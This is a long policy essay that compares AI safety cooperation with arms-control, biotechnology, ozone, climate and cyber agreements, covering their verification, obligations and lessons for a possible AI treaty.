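The treaties banning biological and chemical weapons are equally binding, and nearly every country has joined both. But international inspectors visit chemical plants about 200 times a year, while the biological treaty has four staff and no inspectors. Governments promised much less on AI safety in 2023 and 2024 than in either treaty. Civilian genetic engineering is a closer match to AI, since scientists there also warned of the dangers before anyone had been hurt, and most of the international rules were voluntary.

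### A ban without inspectors

After the gas attacks of the First World War, governments agreed in the Geneva Protocol of 1925 not to use chemical or bacteriological weapons in war, though they could still make and store them. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in March 1975. It forbids parties to develop, produce, stockpile or acquire germs or toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for peaceful purposes, according to the UN disarmament office's *Universalization Toolkit for the Biological Weapons Convention* (2026).

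Because this wording does not name particular germs, it covers organisms that nobody has made yet. It also makes a breach hard to prove, because a laboratory may keep anthrax to test a vaccine, and the same culture could be the start of a weapon. The Arms Control Association's *The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) At A Glance* explains that a country that suspects another can consult it or complain to the UN Security Council, where five countries hold vetoes. Russia complained in 2022 about American-funded laboratories in Ukraine, but the Council rejected its proposal for an investigation.

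The Soviet Union was one of the three governments that held the Biological Weapons Convention's official documents, and it was already building a secret weapons programme when the treaty took effect. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024), in *Governing dual-use technologies*, report that this programme, Biopreparat, ran from 1973 to 1991 and employed more than 50,000 people. It produced large amounts of anthrax and smallpox and prepared some agents for use on intercontinental missiles. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and Soviet officials blamed the deaths on bad meat. Western governments learned how big the programme was only when two of its scientists defected, in 1989 and 1992.

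Governments spent the 1990s trying to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention, until the United States rejected the draft protocol in 2001. Wasil and colleagues give two reasons for the rejection: a country could still hide weapons work at sites it did not have to declare, and inspectors might learn companies' trade secrets. Inspections can be both too limited and too intrusive. Inspectors cannot tell by looking at a fermentation tank whether it made a vaccine or a weapon last month. Production records might show this, but they are what a drug company most wants to hide from its competitors.

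The Biological Weapons Convention now has 189 parties. Egypt, Haiti, Somalia and Syria have signed but not ratified it, and Chad, Djibouti, Eritrea and Israel have done neither. Cost is not the obstacle, since UNODA estimates that Chad would owe $64 for its share. The convention's Implementation Support Unit has four staff, up from three, according to its *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling* (2025). Parties are supposed to report every year on their high-security laboratories, disease outbreaks and vaccine plants, but as of September 2025 the highest total for any year was 113 reports.

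Since 2023 a working group has been negotiating ways to strengthen the Biological Weapons Convention. By the end of August 2026 delegates had agreed, at least informally, on 93.5 per cent of the wording of its report, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). Any one country can block the rest, and the draft leaves verification to another working group. In August delegates were still arguing about whether future checks could be legally binding. Their last session starts on 7 December 2026.

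CBW Events also credits the convention with a major part in keeping biological weapons rare. That may be right, but the treaty's effect is hard to separate from a lack of interest in the weapons. The United States gave up its biological weapons in 1969, three years before the treaty opened for signature, partly because it saw little military use for them.

### How chemical inspections work

The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in January 1993 and took effect in April 1997. It bans making, storing and using chemical weapons, and requires parties to destroy any they have. It also created the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which is based in The Hague and has 193 member states. Israel has signed but not ratified the convention, and Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan have not signed.

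A country that joins the system must first declare its weapons and the factories that made them, and inspectors then watch their destruction. Each country also reports every year on civilian plants that handle chemicals on three lists, or schedules. Schedule 1 covers substances such as sarin that have almost no peaceful use. Schedule 2 covers chemicals that have some peaceful uses but could readily be used as weapons or to make them, and Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry uses in bulk.

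Suppose a factory makes thiodiglycol, a Schedule 2 chemical that is used in ballpoint pen ink and can be turned into mustard gas in one step. If the factory makes more than a tonne a year, its government must declare the factory, and above ten tonnes the factory is open to routine inspection. Inspectors give at least 48 hours' notice, compare the records with what is in the plant, and check that the plant is not making Schedule 1 chemicals. The OPCW (2025) approved 210 industry inspections for 2026 and 241 for 2027. The whole organisation costs about €83 million a year.

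Any party can request a challenge inspection anywhere on another party's territory, including at undeclared sites. The accused country cannot refuse, and the OPCW's executive council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its 41 members vote to do so within 12 hours. The country may protect unrelated secrets by covering equipment, switching off computers or letting inspectors enter only a few rooms, which they choose at random, but it must then show in some other way that it is complying. This "managed access" partly addresses the American worry about trade secrets and could be useful for inspecting AI laboratories.

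No country requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years. A request would embarrass the accuser if the accusation proved false, and might reveal how its spies had discovered a real violation. Wasil and colleagues list the power to request one among those that made inspection regimes effective, but any effect it has had can only have been as a deterrent.

The ban also covers chemicals that are not on the schedules. In February 2026 five European governments concluded that the Russian opposition politician Alexei Navalny had been poisoned with epibatidine, a toxin found in a South American frog. In the *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026), the head of the OPCW replied that any toxic chemical used to harm people counts as a chemical weapon. An AI agreement could use the same design, with a general ban that does not go out of date and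 lists that inspectors use to decide where to look first.

Eight countries declared 72,304 tonnes of chemical weapons, according to NACWC, India's authority for the convention. A plant in Kentucky destroyed the last of them, a rocket filled with sarin, in July 2023, eleven years after the treaty's final deadline. Some of this would have happened without the treaty, because in 1985 Congress had ordered the destruction of most of the American stockpile. Still, hardly any other agreement has gone as far as this one, under which governments destroyed weapons they already had and let foreigners inspect private factories.

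### What Syria hid

According to Flatoff's *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (2026), a sarin attack killed roughly 1,400 people in Ghouta, a suburb of Damascus, in August 2013. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention within weeks, under American and Russian pressure, and gave up the stockpile it declared. But President Bashar al-Assad's forces kept using chemical weapons. The other parties to the convention suspended some of Syria's rights in 2021, but Russia protected it from punishment by the Security Council.

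From 2014, inspectors found 26 problems with Syria's declarations, and they had resolved only seven by March 2026. They made more progress after Assad fell in December 2024 and the new government let them in. In 2026 they found undeclared weapons, including rockets of the type used at Ghouta, according to UN News' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026). In August they confirmed that Syria had destroyed 42 aerial bombs, the Hong Kong broadcaster RTHK (2026) reported.

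Even with a friendly government, the search is difficult. In January 2026 a team went to a base near Aleppo to examine 75 suspicious gas cylinders but learned that somebody had removed them a month earlier. Syrian officials said the cylinders had ended up in a local scrapyard.

Syria's deception was large, but inspectors had a list of the gaps in its declaration while Assad was still in power. The Soviet biological weapons programme ran for about sixteen years before a defector described it. The OPCW could not force Assad to fill the gaps, however, and it has less power outside Syria, the only country where its members have given it a standing mandate to name those responsible for attacks. Its director-general said in March that he had no authority to act on his own initiative over allegations from the war in Sudan.

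### What five agreements can show

Wasil and colleagues examined five security agreements on dual-use technology to find lessons for AI. They described each agreement's purpose, powers and decision-making, along with one case of suspected or actual non-compliance. The table lists those cases and adds how each came to light.

| Agreement | Ways of checking | Case examined | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
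| International Atomic Energy Agency | Inspections | Iran's secret nuclear work | An Iranian opposition group revealed it |
| START treaties on US and Russian nuclear weapons | Mutual inspections, satellites, shared data | Russia stopped allowing inspections | Russia refused openly |
| OPCW | Declarations and inspections | Syria kept using chemical weapons | The attacks had victims and witnesses |
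| Wassenaar Arrangement on arms and technology exports | Voluntary exchange of information | Russia blocked updates to the control lists | Other members saw it in meetings |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Annual reports by the parties | Biopreparat | Defectors |

Their main lesson is that an AI agreement will need strong verification. They also recommend giving the leading AI powers a larger say while keeping regional representation fair, balancing openness with secrecy, letting the rules change with the technology, and offering benefits to countries that join. They warn that inspectors usually depend on another body, such as the Security Council, for enforcement.

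These are sensible recommendations, but the cases support the main one less well than they seem to. Routine inspections did not first expose the problem in any of the five cases. North Korea's false declaration of 1992, which nuclear inspectors did catch, would have been a better example. The method also cannot count the governments that chose not to cheat because they feared inspectors, and this deterrence may be the main benefit of inspections.

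Wasil and colleagues give no rule for choosing their five cases beyond their subject, include no negotiation that ended without an agreement, and use no common measure of success. The two weapons conventions come closest to a fair test of inspections because their bans are so similar. But governments wrote the biological convention in the middle of the Cold War and the chemical one just after it, and the technologies also differ. An army needs tonnes of nerve agent, which are hard to hide, while a few germs in a vial can grow into a new stock within days, so counting them proves little. Inspections might have failed for biological weapons even if everyone had agreed to them.

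Five cases are enough to draw up a list of questions that AI negotiators should answer, but too few to show that verification would make an AI agreement work.

### When scientists feared harm first

Armies had used chemical and biological weapons before governments banned them, but scientists called for limits on genetic engineering before anyone had fallen ill from it. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments, such as giving bacteria new genes for toxins or for resistance to antibiotics. Seven months later about 150 people, mostly biologists, met at Asilomar in California to decide what to do next.

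They replaced the pause with a sliding scale of containment, with tighter precautions for riskier experiments. The precautions ranged from ordinary good practice to sealed laboratories, and researchers could also use weakened bacteria that would die outside the lab. The meeting advised against a few experiments altogether. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health turned these ideas into rules for the scientists it funded, and other countries wrote their own. The feared outbreaks did not happen, and the authorities relaxed the rules within a few years.

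The Asilomar organisers left biological weapons off the agenda. Soviet scientists attended the meeting while their government was building Biopreparat, a biological weapons programme that later used the new genetic methods.

Governments did worse with human cloning. After the birth of Dolly the sheep became public in 1997, almost every government opposed cloning a human baby, and in 2001 France and Germany proposed a treaty against it. But the United States and others also wanted to ban cloning embryos for medical research, which countries such as Britain allowed. The two sides could not agree on a treaty, even one limited to cloning babies. In March 2005 the UN General Assembly adopted a non-binding declaration against all human cloning that is incompatible with human dignity, by 84 votes to 34 with 37 abstentions. Britain and China voted against it, and countries that allowed the research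 could continue it.

In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited as embryos. Three years earlier, scientists at an international meeting had called such experiments irresponsible. A 1997 convention banning heritable genetic changes bound about 30 European countries but not China. A Chinese court sent He to prison for three years, and China later made the practice a crime. The World Health Organization set up an expert committee within weeks of the announcement. In 2021 the committee recommended a global registry of experiments and a way to report dangerous ones. No worldwide treaty followed, so punishment still depends on national law.

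### The closest match

The table uses the same scale of 0 to 3 as before.

| Measure | Biological weapons | Chemical weapons | Civilian biotechnology | AI, 2023–24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 57 years from the gas attacks of 1915 to the convention | 78 years from the same date | 7 months to Asilomar; 8 years from Dolly to the cloning declaration | 7 months to Bletchley |
| Breadth | 189 parties, including all the major powers | 193 parties, including all the major powers | Scientists only at Asilomar; 84 countries for the cloning declaration | 28 countries and the EU, including both leading powers |
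| Obligation | 2 | 2 | 0, except for the European convention | 0 |
| Precision | 1 | 3 | 2 for laboratory rules, 0 for the cloning declaration | 0 to 2 |
| Delegation | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Depth | 1 | 3 | 2 for the moratorium, 0 for the cloning declaration | 1 |

The scores for AI are closest to those for civilian biotechnology. In both fields, experts worried about harm that had not yet happened, and the most precise rules came from the people doing the work. The Seoul company commitments share Asilomar's idea that precautions should grow with the danger. However, governments got involved much sooner with AI than with biotechnology, where none signed anything at Asilomar.

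AI companies have less reason to obey voluntary limits than biologists had to obey the 1974 moratorium on DNA experiments. The biologists could wait a few months with little harm to their work, and many depended on public grants that they could lose. AI companies pay for their own research, and a company that waits may lose customers to one that does not. The moratorium is therefore poor evidence that voluntary limits on AI will hold.

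Vermeer suggests governing AI somewhat like genetic engineering if AI is dangerous and easy to obtain, and somewhat like nuclear technology if AI needs large resources that someone can monitor. Frontier AI is closer to nuclear technology while a company is training a model, and closer to genetic engineering once someone publishes or steals the weights.

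## How does it compare with cooperation on ozone and climate?

Governments agreed to a treaty with binding cuts 13 years after the first scientific warning about the ozone layer. On climate change, they agreed to binding cuts nine years after the public alarm of 1988, but only for some countries. Cooperation on AI safety started faster than either but has produced no binding limits. The environmental record also shows that governments can act before the science is settled, and that they can still do too little after approving the science line by line.

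### From hypothesis to treaty

In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) could destroy the ozone layer. These gases do not burn and are barely toxic, so manufacturers used them in refrigerators, spray cans, foams and electronics. A thinner ozone layer lets through more ultraviolet light, which causes skin cancer and cataracts. The chemical industry attacked the hypothesis. A few countries, including the United States, Canada and Sweden, restricted CFCs anyway, but big producers such as Japan, France, Britain and the Soviet Union opposed regulation, according to *The success and failure of the Montreal Protocol*.

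In March 1985 governments adopted the Vienna Convention, which called for "appropriate measures" but required no cuts in ozone-depleting chemicals. Two months later British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987. The process took longer than the two years that the Rapid Transition Alliance counts from the hole to the treaty, because governments had adopted the Vienna Convention before the hole became public.

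People also exaggerate how many countries signed the Montreal Protocol at first. Twenty-four countries and the European Community signed it on the first day in 1987, according to Plein's *A Story between Success and Challenge* (2007), and the Soviet Union signed that December. The podcast Your Undivided Attention, in *The crisis that united humanity*, says that all 198 members of the United Nations signed that year, but the UN has only 193 members even now. Neither China nor India appears among the signatories and parties in the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990). The most successful environmental treaty therefore began with slightly fewer countries than the Bletchley Declaration.

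### How the Montreal Protocol works

The original Montreal Protocol froze each country's consumption of five CFCs at its 1986 level from July 1989. Consumption had to fall to 80 per cent of that level from July 1993 and to 50 per cent from July 1998. Consumption means production plus imports minus exports, with each gas weighted by the damage a tonne of it does to the ozone layer.

Suppose a country made 10,000 tonnes of CFC-11 for its own use in 1986 and imported 5,000 tonnes of CFC-113. CFC-11 has a weight of 1.0 and CFC-113 a weight of 0.8, so the country's level is 10,000 + 4,000 = 14,000, and its limit from July 1998 is half that, 7,000. It could give up CFC-113 and use 3,000 tonnes less CFC-11, or choose any other mix with a weighted total of 7,000.

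The Montreal Protocol's trade rules put pressure on countries that stayed out. Members had to stop importing ozone-depleting gases from non-members within a year of the treaty taking effect, and later had to stop importing products that contained them. From 1993 a member could no longer subtract exports to non-members when calculating its consumption, so CFCs sold to them counted against its own allowance. A non-member could escape the import bans only by submitting data showing that it was keeping to the treaty's limits.

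Under the 1987 Montreal Protocol, developing countries that used little of the ozone-depleting gases could delay each cut by ten years. The original text was vague about money, but in 1990 the members created a fund, paid for by richer countries, to cover the extra cost of switching to substitutes. A committee with equal numbers of richer and developing countries runs the fund. China joined the protocol in 1991 and India in 1992.

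The Montreal Protocol is unusually easy to tighten. Expert panels review the evidence at least every four years. Members can then require deeper cuts in gases the protocol already covers by a two-thirds vote, if the countries in that majority account for at least half of all consumption. The decision also binds the countries that voted against it, normally after six months. Adding a new gas requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it.

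Members used these powers quickly, turning the 50 per cent cut into a complete ban and adding more gases in 1990 and 1992. The evidence of the protocol's depth is stronger than for most agreements. Every country has now ratified it, and countries have phased out 99 per cent of the substances it controls, according to the International Science Council (2022). Without it, the middle latitudes of the Northern Hemisphere would have lost half their ozone by 2050, according to projections cited by E-International Relations.

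### Did the substitutes come first?

A common explanation for this success is that industry already had replacements for CFCs. *The success and failure of the Montreal Protocol* says that the big producers changed their position after finding substitutes, and that DuPont wanted regulation because it was well placed to sell them.

DuPont, an American company, was the world's largest CFC producer. In 1986 it broke with the rest of the industry by supporting an international cap on the growth of CFC emissions (Falkner, 2005, *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*). That year it also revived its research on substitutes, on which it had spent about $70 million in the late 1970s. But a cap on growth is much weaker than a phase-out, and in 1987 DuPont was still telling Congress that the science was inconclusive, according to the Centre for Public Impact's *The Montreal Protocol*. In 1988 observers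 did not expect commercial production of HFC-134a, a leading replacement for CFCs in refrigerators, before 1993. A year later, DuPont announced that it would start production by the end of 1990.

Dugoua (2021), in *Induced innovation and international environmental agreements*, tested the common explanation by counting American patents and scientific articles that mentioned 14 candidate substitutes. There were few of either before 1987. Afterwards, patents rose by 400 per cent and articles by 500 per cent relative to molecules with similar industrial uses but no connection to ozone, though a second statistical method put the increases at about 135 and 180 per cent. Patents rose gradually, which suggests that companies had not been hiding finished substitutes, since they would probably have rushed to patent them once governments signed the treaty. Chemists had known the molecules for decades,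 but companies did not know how toxic they were or how to make them work in existing equipment.

This is good evidence that finished substitutes for CFCs were not available in 1987. It is weaker evidence that the treaty alone produced them, because scientists established in March 1988 that CFCs caused the Antarctic ozone hole, and companies might have expected tighter rules even without a treaty. Most likely, DuPont believed it could develop substitutes, and the treaty gave DuPont and its competitors a reason to pay for the work.

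Dugoua's findings also complicate the argument by Downs and colleagues that states mostly promise what they would have done anyway. The cuts agreed in 1987 were modest and close to what industry thought feasible. But they were binding, so companies invested in alternatives, which made it easier to agree on a full ban three years later.

### Three climate treaties

Climate change became a prominent public issue in 1988, when the NASA scientist James Hansen told the US Senate that global warming had begun. That year two UN agencies founded the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses published research but doesn't conduct its own. Its first report, in 1990, included policy options. The UN then gave the policy work to a separate negotiating committee and left the panel to supply the science, as *Understanding lessons from the IPCC to inform AMR panel* (2025) recounts.

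The committee produced the Framework Convention on Climate Change in May 1992. The convention is binding, but it set no binding limits on emissions. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding limits, but only for industrialised countries. According to Tech Policy Press' *After Paris*, China's lack of a target helped turn American politicians against the treaty. The United States never ratified it. Canada withdrew in 2011, when it was on course to miss its target by a wide margin.

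Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, nearly every country has a target, but each chooses its own. Harvard International Review's *Envisioning an AI Paris Agreement* correctly describes both Kyoto and Paris as legally binding, but Paris requires countries only to submit targets and report on them, not to meet them. The Seoul company commitments have a similar weakness, because each company sets its own threshold.

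The United States left the Paris Agreement for the second time on 27 January 2026, as Zaelke notes in *How the Montreal Protocol Saved the World Twice*. Joseph Aldy, a Harvard professor of environmental policy, said in the Salata Institute's *Governing a global crisis* that countries had made progress on climate change, but not enough to deal fully with the threat. Global carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels were more than 60 per cent higher in 2024 than in 1990.

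### How governments approve the climate panel's summaries

Governments approve the outline of an IPCC report, comment on drafts, and meet at the end to approve the short summary for policymakers. Scientists write the full report, which governments "accept" as a balanced account without discussing each line (IPCC, 2024).

*Governmental Approval* (De Pryck, 2022) describes the final session, which usually lasts a week. Delegates go through the summary line by line, and the lead authors answer them from a podium. A delegate who dislikes a sentence can ask for clearer or more balanced wording, and the authors can refuse a change that contradicts the report. If they cannot agree, a smaller group looks for a compromise. A sentence passes once nobody objects. If there is no compromise, the summary can record the disagreement, or governments can agree to delete the passage.

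Most of the changes governments request make the text clearer, but some protect national interests. In 2014 governments fought over a graph of emissions by country income group because it could have affected the negotiations that led to the Paris Agreement. The philosopher John Broome, one of the authors that year, recalls that delegates nearly deleted a paragraph on climate justice and became more cooperative when the authors threatened to resign. The session that approved the panel's latest synthesis report ended 49 hours late, according to IISD.

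### Two ways to write a scientific report

The *International AI Safety Report* gives governments much less control.

| | Climate panel | AI report |
|---|---|---|
| Time between full editions | Five to seven years | About a year |
| Final say on the summary | Governments, by consensus, with the authors | The chair and writers |
| What governments do | Approve the outline and the summary | Nominate advisers, who comment |
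| Commitment to the findings | Each government has approved the summary | None |

The difference in speed matters for AI because, on the climate panel's timetable, a report commissioned at Bletchley would have appeared around 2029 and described models no longer in use. The Carnegie Endowment suggested saving time by having separate panels for different parts of the subject, like those under the Montreal Protocol.

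Bengio's writers are also more independent than the climate panel's. The Irish representative thought the interim report's tone was too negative and recorded a dissent, but could not make the writers change it. Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024) note in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* that critics have accused the climate panel of making overly optimistic predictions for the sake of political compromise.

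Government approval is supposed to give the climate panel more influence over governments, because it is awkward for them to dispute findings they have approved. Campaigners have used the summaries as evidence in climate lawsuits for the same reason. But after approving the 2018 summary on 1.5 °C of warming, the United States put on record that its approval did not mean it endorsed all the findings. It then joined Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Russia in opposing a UN text that would have "welcomed" the report. The United States also declined to back the second edition of the AI report, so neither procedure guaranteed a government's continued support.

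Pouget and colleagues wanted both a slow report from the UN that governments would help write and a yearly one by independent scientists. The UN chose independent experts for its AI panel as well, so AI now has two expert assessments but none that governments have approved line by line.

### Agreeing on facts and agreeing to act

Shared science helped governments address both ozone depletion and climate change, but it doesn't explain why they did so much more about ozone. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) lists clear scientific consensus and identifiable alternative technologies among the conditions for the Montreal Protocol's success. But governments signed the protocol six months before scientists established what had caused the ozone hole, and before the alternatives were ready to sell. Governments have approved summaries of the evidence on climate change since 1990, yet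 the world burns more fossil fuel now than it did then.

The cost of acting explains more of the difference. CFCs were a small part of the economy, and a few chemical companies could expect to profit from selling substitutes. Fossil fuels supplied most of the world's energy, and the companies that sold them had much less to gain from the alternatives.

The Bletchley Declaration and the AI report are both mainly agreements about facts. Judging by the climate record, better reports will not by themselves lead governments to limit AI, but without such reports governments would find it harder to agree on what to limit.

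### Does AI have an ozone layer?

Scientists could measure ozone directly and give each gas a number for the damage it did, which let negotiators add CFC-11 to CFC-113. AI has no such measure, and its risks are too varied to add up. The Global Observatory's *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk* (2025) cites a Massachusetts Institute of Technology database of about 1,600 risks, and no common unit covers both fraud and biological weapons. A treaty could instead cover a single danger, such as models that help beginners make pathogens, but governments would still need tests they all trusted. The Network's institutes have found it hard to get matching scores even on school mathematics.

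The argument about substitutes is harder to settle. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), which proposes putting the most advanced AI development under one international body, cites the switch from CFCs to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) as a precedent for moving to safer technology. HFCs spare the ozone layer, but Third Bit's *Lessons from Ozone* (2026) points out that some warm the climate thousands of times more per molecule than carbon dioxide. In 2016, governments had to amend the Montreal Protocol to reduce HFCs too.

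A bigger problem is that the dangerous ability of an AI model is often the one customers pay for, whereas a refrigerator can work without the chlorine that made CFCs harmful. For example, a model that finds software flaws for a company to fix can also find them for a hacker. Some researchers hope to build AI with mathematically proven safety guarantees, which would be closer to a substitute. The lack of one today does not rule out a treaty, since CFC substitutes were not ready in 1987 either. But AI developers have nothing as definite as the short list of molecules that chemists had to try.

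In an online discussion started by Dlal (2024), one person called ozone "an exceptionally easy problem" because a few companies made CFCs in a few plants. Another replied that frontier AI is just as concentrated, with a handful of laboratories in one country. That reply was too simple, since *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) puts Chinese models only about seven months behind American ones. The Montreal Protocol could take effect only once countries with two-thirds of world consumption of the chemicals it controlled had ratified it. A similar rule for computing power would not guarantee that both leading powers joined, because the United States has about 75 per cent and China 15. The threshold would have to be above 85 per cent to require both.

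An AI treaty might also need to loosen over time, whereas the ozone treaty only needed to tighten. Giving up CFCs permanently sacrificed little, but a permanent cap on AI would give up medical and economic benefits that might one day be safe to pursue. Finke found no precise conditions for ending a treaty in any of the agreements surveyed, including Montreal and Paris, and suggests a fixed period after which a new organisation would set conditions for relaxing the cap. Finke also recommends letting countries leave on four months' notice, compared with a year under Montreal. Four months is about how long the fastest builders have needed for a frontier data centre. The short notice period might persuade more governments to join, but would also make it easier for them to leave when another country started to catch up.

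### The result on each measure

The table uses the same scale of 0 to 3 as before.

| Measure | Ozone, 1992 | Climate, Kyoto | Climate, Paris | AI, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 13 years from the hypothesis to binding cuts | 9 years from 1988 | 27 years from 1988 | 7 months to Bletchley; no binding limits after 44 |
| Breadth | All the major powers; later every country | Nearly every country, but targets only for richer ones; United States outside | Nearly every country; United States left in 2026 | Both leading powers at Bletchley; China outside the Network |
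| Obligation | 2 | 2 | 1: must set a target, need not meet it | 0 for the summit texts and the Network |
| Precision | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 to 2 |
| Delegation | 2: a majority can tighten cuts for all | 2: a committee could penalise missed targets | 1: expert review without penalties | 0 |
| Depth | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Governments produced a treaty on AI faster than they produced the framework treaties on ozone and climate, if one counts the Council of Europe's convention, which opened for signature 18 months after the alarm about AI in 2023. But the convention is not yet in force, and it mostly leaves out the training of frontier models. The ozone framework treaty, the Vienna Convention, was also weak, but governments followed it with precise limits two and a half years later. They have not opened negotiations on similar limits for frontier AI.

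## How does it compare with cooperation on cyber security and military AI?

Cooperation on AI safety started faster than cooperation on cyber security or autonomous weapons, but it has nothing as strong as the treaty under which about 80 countries help one another catch computer criminals. Cyber security and autonomous weapons are the two subjects closest to AI safety, since both involve software that has civilian and military uses, is hard to inspect, and matters to the United States, China and Russia. Governments took 17 years to get from the first United Nations resolution on cyber security to a set of voluntary norms. They have discussed autonomous weapons for 12 years without agreeing to negotiate a treaty.

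### Eleven norms for cyberspace

Russia proposed the first resolution in 1998, and the General Assembly adopted it without a vote. Russian diplomats wanted a treaty limiting cyber weapons. The United States, which was well ahead in the technology, preferred to apply existing international law and suspected that Russia also wanted a licence to censor the internet.

The General Assembly passed the question to small groups of experts nominated by governments, who could report only by consensus. The first group ended in 2005 without a report. In 2013 experts agreed that international law applies to what states do online. In July 2015 a group of 20, with American, Russian and Chinese members, agreed on eleven norms. For example, a state should not damage another country's critical infrastructure, such as its power grid, or knowingly let anyone launch attacks from its territory. Later that year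 the Assembly called on every state to follow the norms.

Five months after the experts finished, hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. American prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack. Russia denies responsibility, but if the charges are right, it broke the norm it had helped to write.

Some conduct is harder to judge against the norm. In February 2024 American agencies said that Chinese state hackers had broken into the networks of energy and water companies in the United States, apparently so that they could disrupt them in a future conflict. China denied it. Even if the agencies were right, the norm covers damaging infrastructure or impairing its use, and hackers don't do either by only waiting inside a network.

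Talks in the next group of experts broke down in June 2017. The United States and its allies wanted the group to confirm that a state may defend itself against a cyberattack and must obey the laws of war when it does. Cuba's expert objected publicly that this would legitimise military force, and Russia and China reportedly agreed with him. The General Assembly then set up two rival groups, one proposed by the United States and one by Russia. Both reached consensus in 2021 and reaffirmed the eleven norms, so the breakdown delayed further agreement by about four years but did not undo the earlier work.

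In July 2025 governments agreed to create a permanent forum, the Global Mechanism. *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security*, a summary by the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), covers the forum's first full session in July 2026. Delegates warned that AI makes it faster to find software flaws and easier for unskilled people to carry out cyberattacks. Some asked the forum not to duplicate the UN's separate work on AI, and others complained that governments had blocked outside organisations from attending.

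The forum cannot investigate an attack or punish anyone. Its most practical tool is a directory, opened in 2024, where more than 100 countries list officials whom others can contact in a cyber emergency.

### Two cybercrime treaties

Governments accepted binding rules on cybercrime much sooner than on their own hacking. The Council of Europe opened the Budapest Convention for signature in November 2001. Each party must criminalize certain acts, such as breaking into a computer, and keep a contact point available day and night. If thieves attack a French hospital through a rented server in Japan, French police can ask their Japanese counterparts to make the server's owner keep its records, which might otherwise disappear within days. The French police can then request the records formally.

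The United States has joined the Budapest Convention, but Russia, China and India have not. Russia objects to a provision that lets police obtain data stored abroad with the consent of somebody who has the right to disclose it, without asking the other country's government.

The Budapest Convention needed five ratifications, including three from members of the Council of Europe, and took 31 months to come into force. The Council's AI convention has the same requirement and had one ratification after 27 months. This is slow, but not yet much slower than the Budapest Convention, which went on to work.

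Russia wanted a UN treaty instead and got the General Assembly to start work on one in 2019, over the opposition of the United States and most of Europe. Governments adopted the UN Convention against Cybercrime in December 2024. It covers hacking and fraud but not the "extremism" and "subversion" that Russia had asked for, according to Meduza's *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against ‘extremism’* (2026), and Russia plans to ratify it with reservations. Critics worry more about the convention's rules on sharing evidence, which let governments request data about any crime that carries a maximum sentence of at least four years. In some countries, that includes criticising the authorities.

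By 4 December 2026, 96 countries had signed the UN convention, among them Britain, Canada and Australia but not the United States. Only three had ratified it, out of the 40 it needs to take effect, as Propp (2026), in *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse*, reports. Governments will meet in January to consider adding a protocol. They have not yet settled how the convention's own meetings will run, because a session in January 2026 failed to agree on the role of civil society, according to Anjum and Abdalla (2026), in *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?*

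### The promise on commercial hacking

In September 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would conduct or knowingly support the online theft of trade secrets to give its companies a commercial advantage. They arranged regular meetings of senior officials and a hotline but no inspections, so the agreement is a useful test of what an unverified promise between these two rivals can do.

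Whether the ban covered a theft depended on its purpose. Chinese hackers could steal the design of an American jet engine for China's air force without breaking the promise, because both countries spy and neither had agreed to stop. They would break it if they passed the same design to a Chinese maker of airliners, although the break-in would look the same to the victim.

The security company CrowdStrike reported that hackers it linked to the Chinese government had tried to break into seven American technology and drug companies in the three weeks after the agreement. But in June 2016 another security company, FireEye, found that successful break-ins by groups it suspected of working from China had fallen by about 90 per cent in two years. FireEye counted only the break-ins it could detect, and some hackers may have become better at hiding, but few people in the field disputed that the drop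 was large.

It is much less clear that the promise caused the drop, because the decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the two presidents met. The United States had charged five Chinese army officers with commercial hacking in May 2014. Xi was also reorganising the army and cracking down on corruption, which probably left officers with less freedom to steal secrets for private clients. Weeks before the 2015 meeting, American officials said they were preparing sanctions.

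The improvement did not last. In November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior official at the US National Security Agency, said China had gone well beyond the bounds of the agreement. The two countries were in a trade war by then, so American officials had a reason to publicise violations, but American companies were also reporting more break-ins.

I don't think the promise deserves all the credit, but the evidence is too thin to rule out that it helped.

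The promise and the threat of sanctions together most likely prolonged a decline that had already begun. The promise also had a kind of informal monitoring, because break-ins have victims and security companies make money investigating them. If a government secretly broke a promise not to train AI models above a certain size, it might not be discovered this way, because no victim would call in an investigator.

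### Twelve years of talks on autonomous weapons

Autonomous weapons, once switched on, identify, select and attack targets without further human intervention. Governments have discussed them since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular weapons through separate protocols. In 1995 its members banned blinding lasers before any army had used them widely, so the forum can act early. But armies had little need for blinding lasers, whereas they want autonomy for many purposes.

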